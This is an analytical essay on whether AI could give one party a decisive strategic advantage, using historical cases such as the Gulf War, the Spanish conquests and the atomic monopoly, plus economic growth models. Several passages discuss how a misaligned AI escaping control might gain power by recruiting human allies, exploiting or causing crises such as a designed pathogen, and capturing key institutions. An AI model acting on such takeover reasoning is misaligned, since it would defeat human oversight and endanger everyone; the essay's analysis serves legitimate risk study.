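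A leader might also hold back because of the harm that conquest would cause, but that harm shrinks as the advantage grows. Conquering the world with the atomic bombs of the 1940s would have meant killing vast numbers of people. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anybody, and would therefore be much more tempted to act. He also imagines the leader using extremely effective propaganda for global unity to persuade most people everywhere to lay down their arms. If the aim were a fair and representative world government, he doubts that there would be a cogent moral objection. But there is at least one, because people who agree under the influence of irresistible propaganda have not freely consented.

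Pimpale argues that having a decisive advantage cannot be separated from being willing to use it. A weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as a decisive advantage. Pimpale therefore defines the advantage as the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. On this definition, a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

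The objection is right about threats, because nobody gives in to a threat they know is empty. But an election, a coup or a theft can suddenly give the same weapon to someone more willing to use it. Judging how dangerous it is to build something requires knowing what its next owner could do with it, so it is more useful to treat capability and willingness as separate questions.

### A position and a deed

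A party can have a decisive strategic advantage without performing a pivotal act, because the advantage is a position and a pivotal act is something a party does. The party might never use its advantage, or it might conquer others but let the race to superintelligence continue. Enhancing human intelligence might be a pivotal act without giving anyone power over everyone else.

Even a forceful pivotal act may require less than a decisive advantage. A party that wants to destroy the world's GPUs once only has to succeed once, perhaps by surprise, and doesn't need to survive the owners' retaliation. World domination requires the ability to overcome any opposition for as long as the domination lasts.

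Pimpale's definition brings decisive advantage and pivotal acts closer together, since stopping everyone else from developing stronger technology is roughly what many people now mean by a pivotal act. The definition also allows for an advantage gained peacefully. Countries could agree to build advanced AI in one joint project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and to severely punish any country that broke away. The project's joint leadership would then have a decisive advantage without anyone having fought for it, though it would be backed by the threat of force.

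### Who expects what

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI into three doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, the first party to build superintelligence will control it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to the extinction doctrine, superintelligence will be just as powerful, but people will lose control of it, and humanity will die out or permanently lose power. The replacement doctrine covers everyone who expects AI to take over much or nearly all human work while separate states and a recognisable economy continue to exist.

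The clearest examples are Aschenbrenner for dominance, Yudkowsky for extinction and the computer scientist Yann LeCun for replacement. Aschenbrenner wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". LeCun puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at zero. Many others don't fit neatly under one heading. Amodei appears under all three because he has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and has described a future in which AI speeds up science within a familiar political order.

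Amadori and colleagues work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, and they call for urgent international coordination. They collected published statements and did not poll anyone, so their survey can't show how common each doctrine is. Their scheme also has no obvious place for people who expect AI to change everything without producing a single winner. The survey lists Christiano's estimate of a 50 percent chance of extinction from loss of control, yet in 2014 he doubted that one small group would get so far ahead.

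Some version of the dominance doctrine has reached the top of American politics. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's statement from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think that a state with a decisive advantage could replace a world of independent powers with a hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped control might end up at its top. The political scientist James Fearon, one of the doubters they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others they cite expect spies to make any lead short-lived. The think tank RAND takes no side on how events will go, but it advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

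People can agree that a decisive advantage is possible and still disagree about what to do. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of a race tend to treat as one: that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage, that American dominance would be good for the United States, that the country could achieve it soon enough to justify the expense, and that racing is its best option even after rivals react. Mateusz mainly doubts the claim about timing, because nobody knows under what conditions AI could improve itself quickly enough. The advocates also tend to assume that China is seeking a decisive advantage too. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and Mateusz found that Chinese leaders talked a good deal in early 2025 about leading the world in AI, a much smaller ambition than ruling the world.

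## What history shows about large technology gaps

No party has ever had a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world, so there is no direct evidence of how large a technology lead it would take. The indirect evidence comes from thought experiments about battles between armies of different eras, and from wars in which one side's technology was decades ahead.

### A modern country in 1900

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines all of 1939 Germany arriving in 1910. He guesses that it would stand about 400 Elo points above the rest of the world combined, a lead that in chess means the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time. He also claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the world of thirty years earlier. His main evidence comes from naval history, where iron-hulled steamships made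 the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thinks one ship of a new type could often have beaten a whole fleet of the old type. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Germany in 1939 also depended on imported oil, iron ore and rubber, which it would have had to get from a world it was fighting.

A wider gap makes it easier to see what such a lead consists of. Suppose today's United States appeared in 1900, when the world had about 1.6 billion people and no aeroplanes. The outcome would depend on how much of the country was sent back in time.

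If the whole present-day United States were moved to 1900, with its about 340 million people and their farms, oilfields and factories, no army or navy of the time could resist it for long. Militaries then had no way to find a modern submarine or hit a jet bomber. The country would lose its satellites and its imports, including advanced chips from Taiwan. But it could feed itself, make its own ammunition and launch new satellites, so it would grow stronger every year.

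If the armed forces arrived alone, with the stocks they now hold, they could still sink every fleet in the world within months, but they would then weaken. Fuel might be manageable, because jet fuel is a kind of kerosene and refineries in 1900 already made kerosene for lamps. Spare parts and munitions would be a much bigger problem, since nobody could make a turbine blade, a guidance chip or a replacement for a fired missile. The commanders would have a few years at most to turn their firepower into something longer-lasting, such as the loyalty of governments that had factories.

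A lone traveller who brought only modern knowledge to 1900 would have very little power. A modern engineer knows how to make things with modern tools, which 1900 lacks. Making a microchip takes machines that contain microchips, as well as extremely pure chemicals that other specialised machines produce. Even a complete set of today's manuals would leave large gaps, because industries abandon old methods and seldom record every step from one generation of tools to the next. No single person understands more than a small part of modern technology. Some knowledge would be easier to use. Mathematics needs hardly any equipment, and a doctor could tell the chemists of 1900 to look for an antibiotic in mould. But the traveller would still need other people's workshops, money and protection, and would soon be working for whichever government provided them.

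An AI that has just become superintelligent inside a data centre starts out more like the lone traveller than the transplanted country. Its ideas may be decades ahead of the factories around it. Unlike the traveller, it could work out the missing steps itself, and do so quickly by running many copies. A state that has spent several years building what its AI designs would be more like the transplanted country.

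### How many people it takes to hold a world

If today's US military were sent back to 1900 and defeated every army, it would still have 1.6 billion people to govern. A common rule of thumb for keeping order in a troubled country is 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, which comes to 32 million for the world of 1900. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, fewer than one for every 1,000 people alive then. Even if the whole country were sent back, the occupation would require nearly a tenth of its total population.

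A force also has to be large enough to let soldiers go home between tours. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), RAND analyst James Quinlivan calculated that soldiers on six-month tours get two years between tours if a fifth of the force is deployed at any one time. At that rate, keeping 32 million soldiers deployed would take a force of 160 million, almost half the current US population.

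The evidence for the number 20 is weaker than its popularity suggests. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan looked at 13 historical cases and concluded that success required this ratio. In his 1995 article, Quinlivan is more cautious and calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952, during a communist insurgency, and about the same in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. India had 5.7 per 1,000 in Punjab during a Sikh insurgency. In occupied Germany, American planners created a constabulary of only 2.2 per 1,000, close to the ratio of police officers to inhabitants in the United States. At that ratio, 3.5 million people could police the world of 1900, but Germany had surrendered and its population mostly did not fight the occupiers.

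Quinlivan bases the size of the force on the population rather than the number of guerrillas, because the force has to protect people wherever they live and cut guerrillas off from their support. Not all of the force has to come from abroad. Of the roughly 111,000 in Malaya, about 71,000 were police and special constables, most of them recruited locally, which left about 7 soldiers per 1,000 residents.

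British India is a more extreme example. In 1900 Britain ruled nearly 300 million people there with roughly 75,000 British soldiers, or one for every 4,000 inhabitants, and about twice as many Indian soldiers. Indian princes, landlords, clerks and police officers did most of the governing. At that ratio, 400,000 foreign soldiers could hold a world of 1.6 billion people, and the United States has about three times that many troops today. The estimate for holding such a world therefore ranges from 400,000 to 32 million foreign soldiers, depending on how many of the conquered are willing to help. Britain took about a century to build that cooperation in India.

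Recent occupiers have faced the same problem. In *The Beginner's Guide to Nation-Building*, a RAND handbook, Dobbins, Jones and colleagues write that invading a country is "by no means the most demanding aspect" of nation-building. They would usually rather keep flawed local police, under close supervision, than leave the streets to criminals and extremists. In Kosovo in 1999, foreigners took over law enforcement from the first day. Doing the same in Iraq, which had twelve times the population, would have taken 60,000 international police officers, far more than were then serving worldwide.

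Machines might replace the local helpers. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with millions of robotic police, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and lie detectors that almost never fail. Such a force would need no home leave and would not come to sympathise with the people it watched. By the rule of thumb, policing today's eight billion people would take about 160 million officers. Factories already make roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so if anyone could design a robot able to do the job, building enough of them might take years rather than generations.

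A conqueror may also have aims that don't require an occupation. The transplanted United States could forbid everyone else to build warships and bomb any shipyard that kept building them, without governing the villages. Preventing others from making advanced chips would likewise require watching only a limited number of factories. The figure of 32 million applies to a ruler who wants to keep order everywhere and has neither willing locals nor capable machines to help.

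### The Gulf War of 1991

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and early the next year an American-led coalition drove its army out. Aschenbrenner uses the war to show how much a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had months to entrench. The ground war took 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The Project on Defense Alternatives puts Iraqi military deaths at 20,000 to 26,000, so the top of Aschenbrenner's range is probably too high, but Iraq's losses were far greater than the coalition's by either estimate.

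In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. An Iraqi engineer would have understood all of these. Aschenbrenner infers that a decisive advantage doesn't require "godlike" inventions, and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's if the AI packed decades of military research into that time.

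The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology explains only part of why the coalition lost so few soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. It lost fewer than one in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, and even the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three. Biddle argues that bombing does not fully explain this, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign and at least 600 of them belonged to divisions that resisted. Nor, in his view, do superior tanks, because the US Marines had fewer losses than the Army despite mostly driving tanks from the 1960s without the new sights, guns or armour. In mock battles in the Mojave Desert, Army units with the newest American tanks also nearly always lost to a well-drilled opposing force that simulated the Soviet-designed T-72, the best tank Iraq had.

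Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes allowed the coalition's weapons to work as well as they did on the test range. On February 26, nine American tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles ran into the positions of a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. In about 40 minutes they destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds revealed each position from thousands of metres away on the flat desert, and American crews saw their rounds pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it and keep going. Iraqi outposts sent no warning. Many crews were probably outside their vehicles, and some seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and run to the shelters.

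A tank dug in properly would have been hidden from the thermal sights and protected by solid earth. The same mistakes would have been less deadly against older weapons, which is why earlier armies with equally poor skills had not suffered such one-sided defeats. Biddle concludes that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects, and that against a competent defender the coalition might have suffered the heavy losses that planners had feared.

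This makes it risky to predict a military result from the length of a technology lead alone. But a superintelligent planner could supply skill as well as technology, and might find weaknesses in a defence that no human staff would notice. The defenders could have AI too, and even a less capable system could advise them to dig in their tanks and post sentries. Biddle's argument therefore matters most when the weaker side has access to reasonably good AI and follows its advice.

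The coalition also had the use of Saudi ports and airfields and more than five months to assemble its forces, which technology alone could not have provided. It then bombed for about six weeks before the main ground attack. Iraq never closed the technology gap, and was further behind when American forces returned in 2003. The 1991 victory still left Saddam Hussein in power, because the coalition had set out only to free Kuwait.

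### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo thinks much smaller advantages can sometimes be enough. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he recounts three early sixteenth-century campaigns in which small European forces defeated much larger societies.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but lost control of the city and fled with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 and captured it. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his retinue, captured him and ruled for a time by giving orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to dominate its trade, even though some of his opponents had more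 cannons.

The Spanish had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs or Incas had, but armoured men could still be killed and powder ran short. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He credits the rest of the Spanish success to better strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from earlier conquests, while their opponents had never met anything like them. Pizarro, for example, probably copied Cortés's tactic of taking hostages.

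The main objection, which Matthew Barnett raised in reply to the essay, is disease. Europeans had brought smallpox to the Americas and had far more immunity to it. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir several years before Pizarro's campaign, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, it struck between Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlan and his final assault. Barnett also points to Africa, where people had the same immunity as Europeans and Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. By then, Europeans had quinine against malaria.

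Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 percent, invaders outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one, and their victory would still need explaining. Barnett answered that a society that loses most of its people doesn't keep a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command also collapses. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo has a point about timing in Mexico, since Cortés had captured the emperor and won over important allies before the epidemic, but Barnett's case is much stronger for Peru.

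Epidemics played no part in Afonso's campaign, which makes it Kokotajlo's best evidence against the disease explanation. But the campaign fell far short of a takeover. Portugal held fortified harbours, which its ships could supply and defend, and did not try to rule the large empires inland. Afonso never completed his plan at sea either. Kokotajlo says he had done so by 1513, but Afonso failed to capture Aden that year, so he never closed the Red Sea route to his rivals.

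Local allies explain much of how so few Spaniards conquered the Aztecs. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so his army was at most about 1 percent Spanish. Many of the native warriors came from Tlaxcala, a state that resented the Aztecs and had its own reasons to destroy them. The conquest can be described as a rebellion within Mexico that foreigners joined and later took over. The Spanish then broke their treaties with their allies, who realized too late that the Spanish had been using them.

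The three examples also leave out the expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo says that there were few failed attempts, but there were some in North America. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led a Spanish force to arrest Cortés in 1520 and lost to him, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528. Four members of the expedition reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, wandered for years and died without conquering anything. Both expeditions had weapons like those of Cortés and met people without immunity to European diseases, but neither found an empire with a single ruler whose capture would have given them control of a whole administration.

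The Spanish kept their advantage long enough to capture the capitals, but then it began to shrink. Within a few years, some Inca fighters were using captured horses and weapons, and they wiped out several columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not end Inca resistance until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

The cases make it plausible that an AI with few resources could gain power by choosing the right human allies. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between robots and humanity. In this scenario, the advisers end up in charge. An AI might also resemble the Spanish in other ways. It could exploit a crisis, or cause one by designing a pathogen, and it could look for institutions where controlling a few people or computers gives it control of everything below them. One difference is that the Aztecs had no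 warning that such visitors were possible, whereas people have been writing about AI takeover for decades. They still might not recognise one in time.

### The American atomic monopoly

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was a smaller advantage than it looks in retrospect, though people often cite it as proof that a decisive advantage can be left unused. The American stockpile held about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later, and about fifty in 1948. A team of several dozen people needed about two days to assemble each bomb, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them.

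In May 1949 a military committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the planned US atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and by 1949 it had about 1.6 million people in its armed forces. Occupying a country of roughly 180 million with 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants would have taken 3.6 million soldiers.

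The United States could not use its nuclear monopoly to dictate terms even in Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the city's western sectors. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the sectors by air for almost a year instead of forcing the roads open. It also failed to trade its monopoly for international control. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority had taken charge of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused.

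While only the United States had nuclear weapons, some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. But President Truman did not. A war would have been long and bloody, though, so his restraint is weak evidence about what someone with a truly decisive advantage would do.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. He thinks democracies could use a lead in AI as the United States used its nuclear lead, by offering help with peaceful uses in exchange for a promise not to build weapons, backed by American military power. That bargain did limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it came after the United States had lost its early lead. The treaty that established it dates from 1968, when five countries had already tested nuclear weapons.

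The American nuclear monopoly would have mattered more if the United States had been able to make bombs faster. This limit on physical production is the part of the history most relevant to AI. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, so a lead in software can take effect almost at once. But factories still have to build drones, interceptors and robots. A frontrunner might know how to build a decisive weapon but have only a handful, as the United States did in 1946.

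### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the stronger side kept its technological lead throughout and still failed. At the peak in 1969, the United States had more than 500,000 troops in South Vietnam, along with heavy bombers, thousands of helicopters and nuclear weapons it did not use. South Vietnam had about 17 million people, so there were around 30 American troops alone per 1,000 residents, well above the rule of thumb for counterinsurgency. North Vietnam took South Vietnam in 1975, two years after American forces had left.

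This is consistent with Quinlivan's view that adequate numbers are necessary but not sufficient. He also excluded wars in which the other side fields regular armies, as North Vietnam did. The Soviet Union and China kept North Vietnam armed, and the United States did not invade it, partly because it feared war with China. American leaders also had to answer to voters, who tired of the casualties long before the North Vietnamese leadership did.

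In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001. According to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003), this took only 300 American special forces soldiers on the ground, working with aircraft, guided bombs and the fighters of the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition. By mid-2003 there were 15,000 American and allied soldiers in the country, still less than one per 1,000 inhabitants. Around 2011, some 130,000 foreign troops and 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police raised the ratio to roughly 15 per 1,000 on paper. The Taliban nevertheless retook Kabul in August 2021, almost twenty years after losing it, without ever having had an air force that could challenge the American one.

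Planners had a warning before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Dupuy Institute, Quinlivan had applied his ratio to the country and estimated that an occupation would need 500,000 foreign troops. The coalition used roughly a third of that. It also barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs, and so dismissed many of the local people it needed. Dobbins and colleagues describe the removal of large numbers of experienced officers and thousands of teachers, some of whom had joined the party only because their jobs required it.

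More foreign soldiers would not necessarily have won these wars. RAND's *Limited Intervention* found that foreign forces can help save a partner government from defeat, but on average do not make a decisive victory more likely, however many troops are sent. The finding is weak evidence about a conqueror prepared to use any means, because it concerns governments fighting rebels with the help of foreign forces whose aims were usually limited.

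Some of the obstacles would be lower for a party with superintelligence. It could fight with machines instead of risking soldiers' lives, and a dictator or a misaligned AI would not have to satisfy voters. Occupiers have generally struggled to tell insurgents from everyone else because people who knew would not tell them. Pervasive surveillance might solve much of that problem. It would help less with building a government that people will defend after the occupiers leave, but a conqueror with enough machines might plan to stay permanently.

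The failures also depended on what the United States wanted. It drove al-Qaeda out of its Afghan bases in a few months, then spent the rest of the war trying to create a stable and friendly state. A campaign only to destroy all of another country's advanced chip factories would look more like those first few months, repeated whenever someone rebuilt a factory.

### Objections to arguing from such cases

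People with opposite theories can cite the same war as evidence. The Dupuy Institute describes a dispute between "technocrats", who took the Gulf War as confirmation that technology decides wars, and "humanists", who thought the training and dedication of American troops mattered more. The historian Carter Malkasian shows how the technocrats' view can outlast contrary evidence. He writes that the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the American belief that air power could do most of the fighting, although large local armies were fighting on the ground in both.

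The cases are also few, and each has many causes. Biddle could use a detailed computer reconstruction of 73 Easting, which lets researchers change one factor, such as the thermal sights or the Iraqi sand mounds, and rerun the battle, but nobody can rerun the conquest of Mexico without smallpox. Kokotajlo presents Afonso as a successful prediction because he looked for a third conqueror and found one, but a search for conquerors misses the people who tried and failed.

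The value of a thirty-year technology lead has varied greatly over time. HMS *Victory*, launched in 1765, was Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar forty years later, so a thirty-year lead in shipbuilding would have meant little in 1805, though it would have meant a great deal by 1905. The pace of progress also varies between fields. The B-52 bomber first flew in 1952 and is still in service, but its electronics have changed beyond recognition. If AI speeds up some fields and not others, a "thirty-year" lead will be thirty years in software and perhaps five in shipbuilding, a combination no past army has had.

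OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) suggests that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than single weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, was built for merchant shipping, but it let navies find their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them. The paper's closest parallel to AI is the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together and governments took decades to adjust. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed for the paper, expects AI's military effect to depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. This was true of earlier technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the absorbing itself, by redesigning the organisation and training its staff.

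Thought experiments about time travel also leave out the build-up. If a modern power suddenly appeared in 1900, other countries would have had no chance to spy on it, copy it or form an alliance against it beforehand. Real rivals would see at least part of a lead develop. They would also have fairly recent AI and, in some cases, nuclear weapons, so a laboratory whose technology seems a century ahead may have a much smaller military advantage than that gap suggests.

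Finally, the technology in all these cases was a tool that people used to carry out their own plans. An AI that escaped its makers' control would itself be a party to the conflict, with no territory or population to defend or draw on. Cortés's conquest of Mexico is a closer precedent for that situation than the Gulf War, because he began with little and depended on persuading others, such as the Tlaxcalans, to fight for him. But he was a human dealing with other humans, and historians still disagree about why he won.

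## How a small lead could grow, and what would shrink it

In the Gulf War, the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, whereas AI developers are months apart. Anyone who expects AI to give one party a decisive advantage has to explain how a lead of months could grow to decades before others catch up.

### Turning months into years

The simplest explanation for how a small lead could grow is that faster research multiplies it. The frontrunner's technology lead is roughly its calendar lead times how much faster it is progressing than the ordinary historical pace. A three-month lead becomes 2.5 years of ordinary progress if research runs 10 times faster, and 25 years if it runs 100 times faster. To match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, a frontrunner three months ahead would need research to run 80 to 120 times faster.

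The formula is for a constant speed-up over the three months. If the speed-up changes, the lead depends on its average. For example, a speed-up that climbs exponentially from 10 to 100 over three months averages 39, which gives a technology lead of just under ten years.

The formula also treats all research as equally easy to speed up. Suppose a new aircraft takes ten years to develop, with six years of design and calculation and four of wind tunnels, test flights and tooling. If AI makes the design and calculation 100 times faster but the physical work takes as long as before, the aircraft still takes slightly more than four years. That is an overall speed-up of about 2.5, so a three-month lead is worth about seven months of work at the old pace. AI could shorten some of the physical work too, by replacing tests with simulations or running more of them at once, but some tests, such as those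 for metal fatigue, would still take time.

The time needed to build factories also limits the advantage of a small lead. A frontrunner that is three months ahead has each new design to itself for only three months, however advanced the design is. If a factory for a new weapon takes two years to build, the follower will have the same design long before the factory produces its first weapon.

For now, the speed-up is small. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had sped up about twofold, so a three-month lead is worth about six months of progress at the company's earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

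Higher figures in circulation often measure something else. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up of labour as one where the company would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. Even a fourfold speed-up of labour would raise the pace of progress by less than four times, because researchers also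 have to wait for experiments to run.

### Growth that speeds itself up

A lead can also widen even if no one changes what they do. Let y be a party's strength, measured as technology or economic output, and y' the rate at which it grows. The leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9.

Under ordinary exponential growth (y' = y), each party grows in proportion to its size, so both multiply by the same factor in the same time. A follower that starts at 90 percent of the leader's strength stays at 90 percent.

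Now suppose y' = y². A party that is twice as strong grows four times as fast, so its percentage growth rate is twice as high. A party that starts at y₀ reaches y₀ / (1 − y₀t) at time t, which gives these values:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Follower as a share of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 8% |

The equation gives the leader infinite strength at t = 1, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only until some limit takes hold. The calendar lead stays fixed, with the follower always exactly where the leader was 0.11 time units earlier, but the leader gains more and more strength in that interval. This is the same multiplication as before, except that the speed-up keeps rising.

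A lead can also shrink. If y' is the square root of y, so that progress gets harder as a party gets stronger, the leader stands at 36 when t = 10 and the follower at 35.4, or 98 percent of the leader's level. Whether a small lead grows or shrinks therefore depends partly on whether better AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is disputed. It also depends on how much the parties buy, copy or steal from each other, which these equations leave out.

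### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the y' = y² equation to national economies and then asks how trade and copying would change the result. A country that produced more than 99 percent of the world's output might have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

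A richer economy can't quickly add workers today, because people take about twenty years to grow up. If AI and robots could do all human work, an economy could spend its output on more machines, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output. Davidson expects growth to accelerate as a result, though he says most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. For one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, output might double in weeks.

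Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade benefit from each other's growth, so the bigger trading bloc grows faster, even if its members are small. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output. If it stopped trading with the other 75 percent, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others on its own. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70 percent. This works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3 and make the American share 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than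 half of world output.

But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on many other specialised suppliers. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. An American economy that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output doubled every month, it would make up the loss in about seven weeks. The United States might even avoid the loss by separating gradually or by using the threat of separation to get better terms.

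Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers, much harder to dismiss. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of performance against computation, and the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Selling products can also spread technology, because customers can train their own models on an AI's answers or take robots apart to learn how they work.

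The leader would also lose money by keeping its technology at home. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build robots with the machines they already have. AI can do the thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American companies would compete fiercely to sell their AI abroad. The first robots, and the robots they built, would then be in Germany. Washington could forbid the sales, but that would cost American companies a lot of revenue, and Chinese companies might get the business instead.

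Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States is united enough for this, or that Americans would want to impoverish other democracies. A small group that had seized power might make the effort. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies would more likely extend their existing export controls on AI chips until they outgrew the authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might fear that a majority would later do the same to the rest, like Bostrom's hundred conspirators. A shared ideology could reassure them, and a single country would have a government to keep its economy together.

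Kokotajlo thought Davidson overestimated how readily the leader's technology would spread to others. He argued that if the leader is moving at 100 times the normal speed, a new product will be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere have spent months taking it apart and working out how to make it. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too, and that working from a finished product is easier than inventing one. Kokotajlo turned out to be picturing a country six months behind in the middle of an intelligence explosion, with far weaker AI than the leader's, while Davidson was picturing one that could buy nearly equal AI, or would have it once the explosion levelled off.

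Davidson then granted that Germany might be too slow to catch up if it were six months behind in a very fast explosion. But he thought it might have time to recover if the software explosion ended years before the build-up of robots and factories did. Kokotajlo expected the two to overlap, so that the leader would already own more than half of the useful industry when the others got comparable AI. They therefore disagree largely about how fast factories can multiply, and nobody has direct evidence on that.

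Expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than anyone who stayed on Earth. A country with 60 percent of world output might capture only 60 percent of this energy, especially if others understood what was at stake. Expansion would then make its share permanent, if not larger. Davidson points out that without new resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. If the leader already owned 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would stay ahead even when everyone's technology was equally good.

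### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, because thinking alone does not produce most goods.

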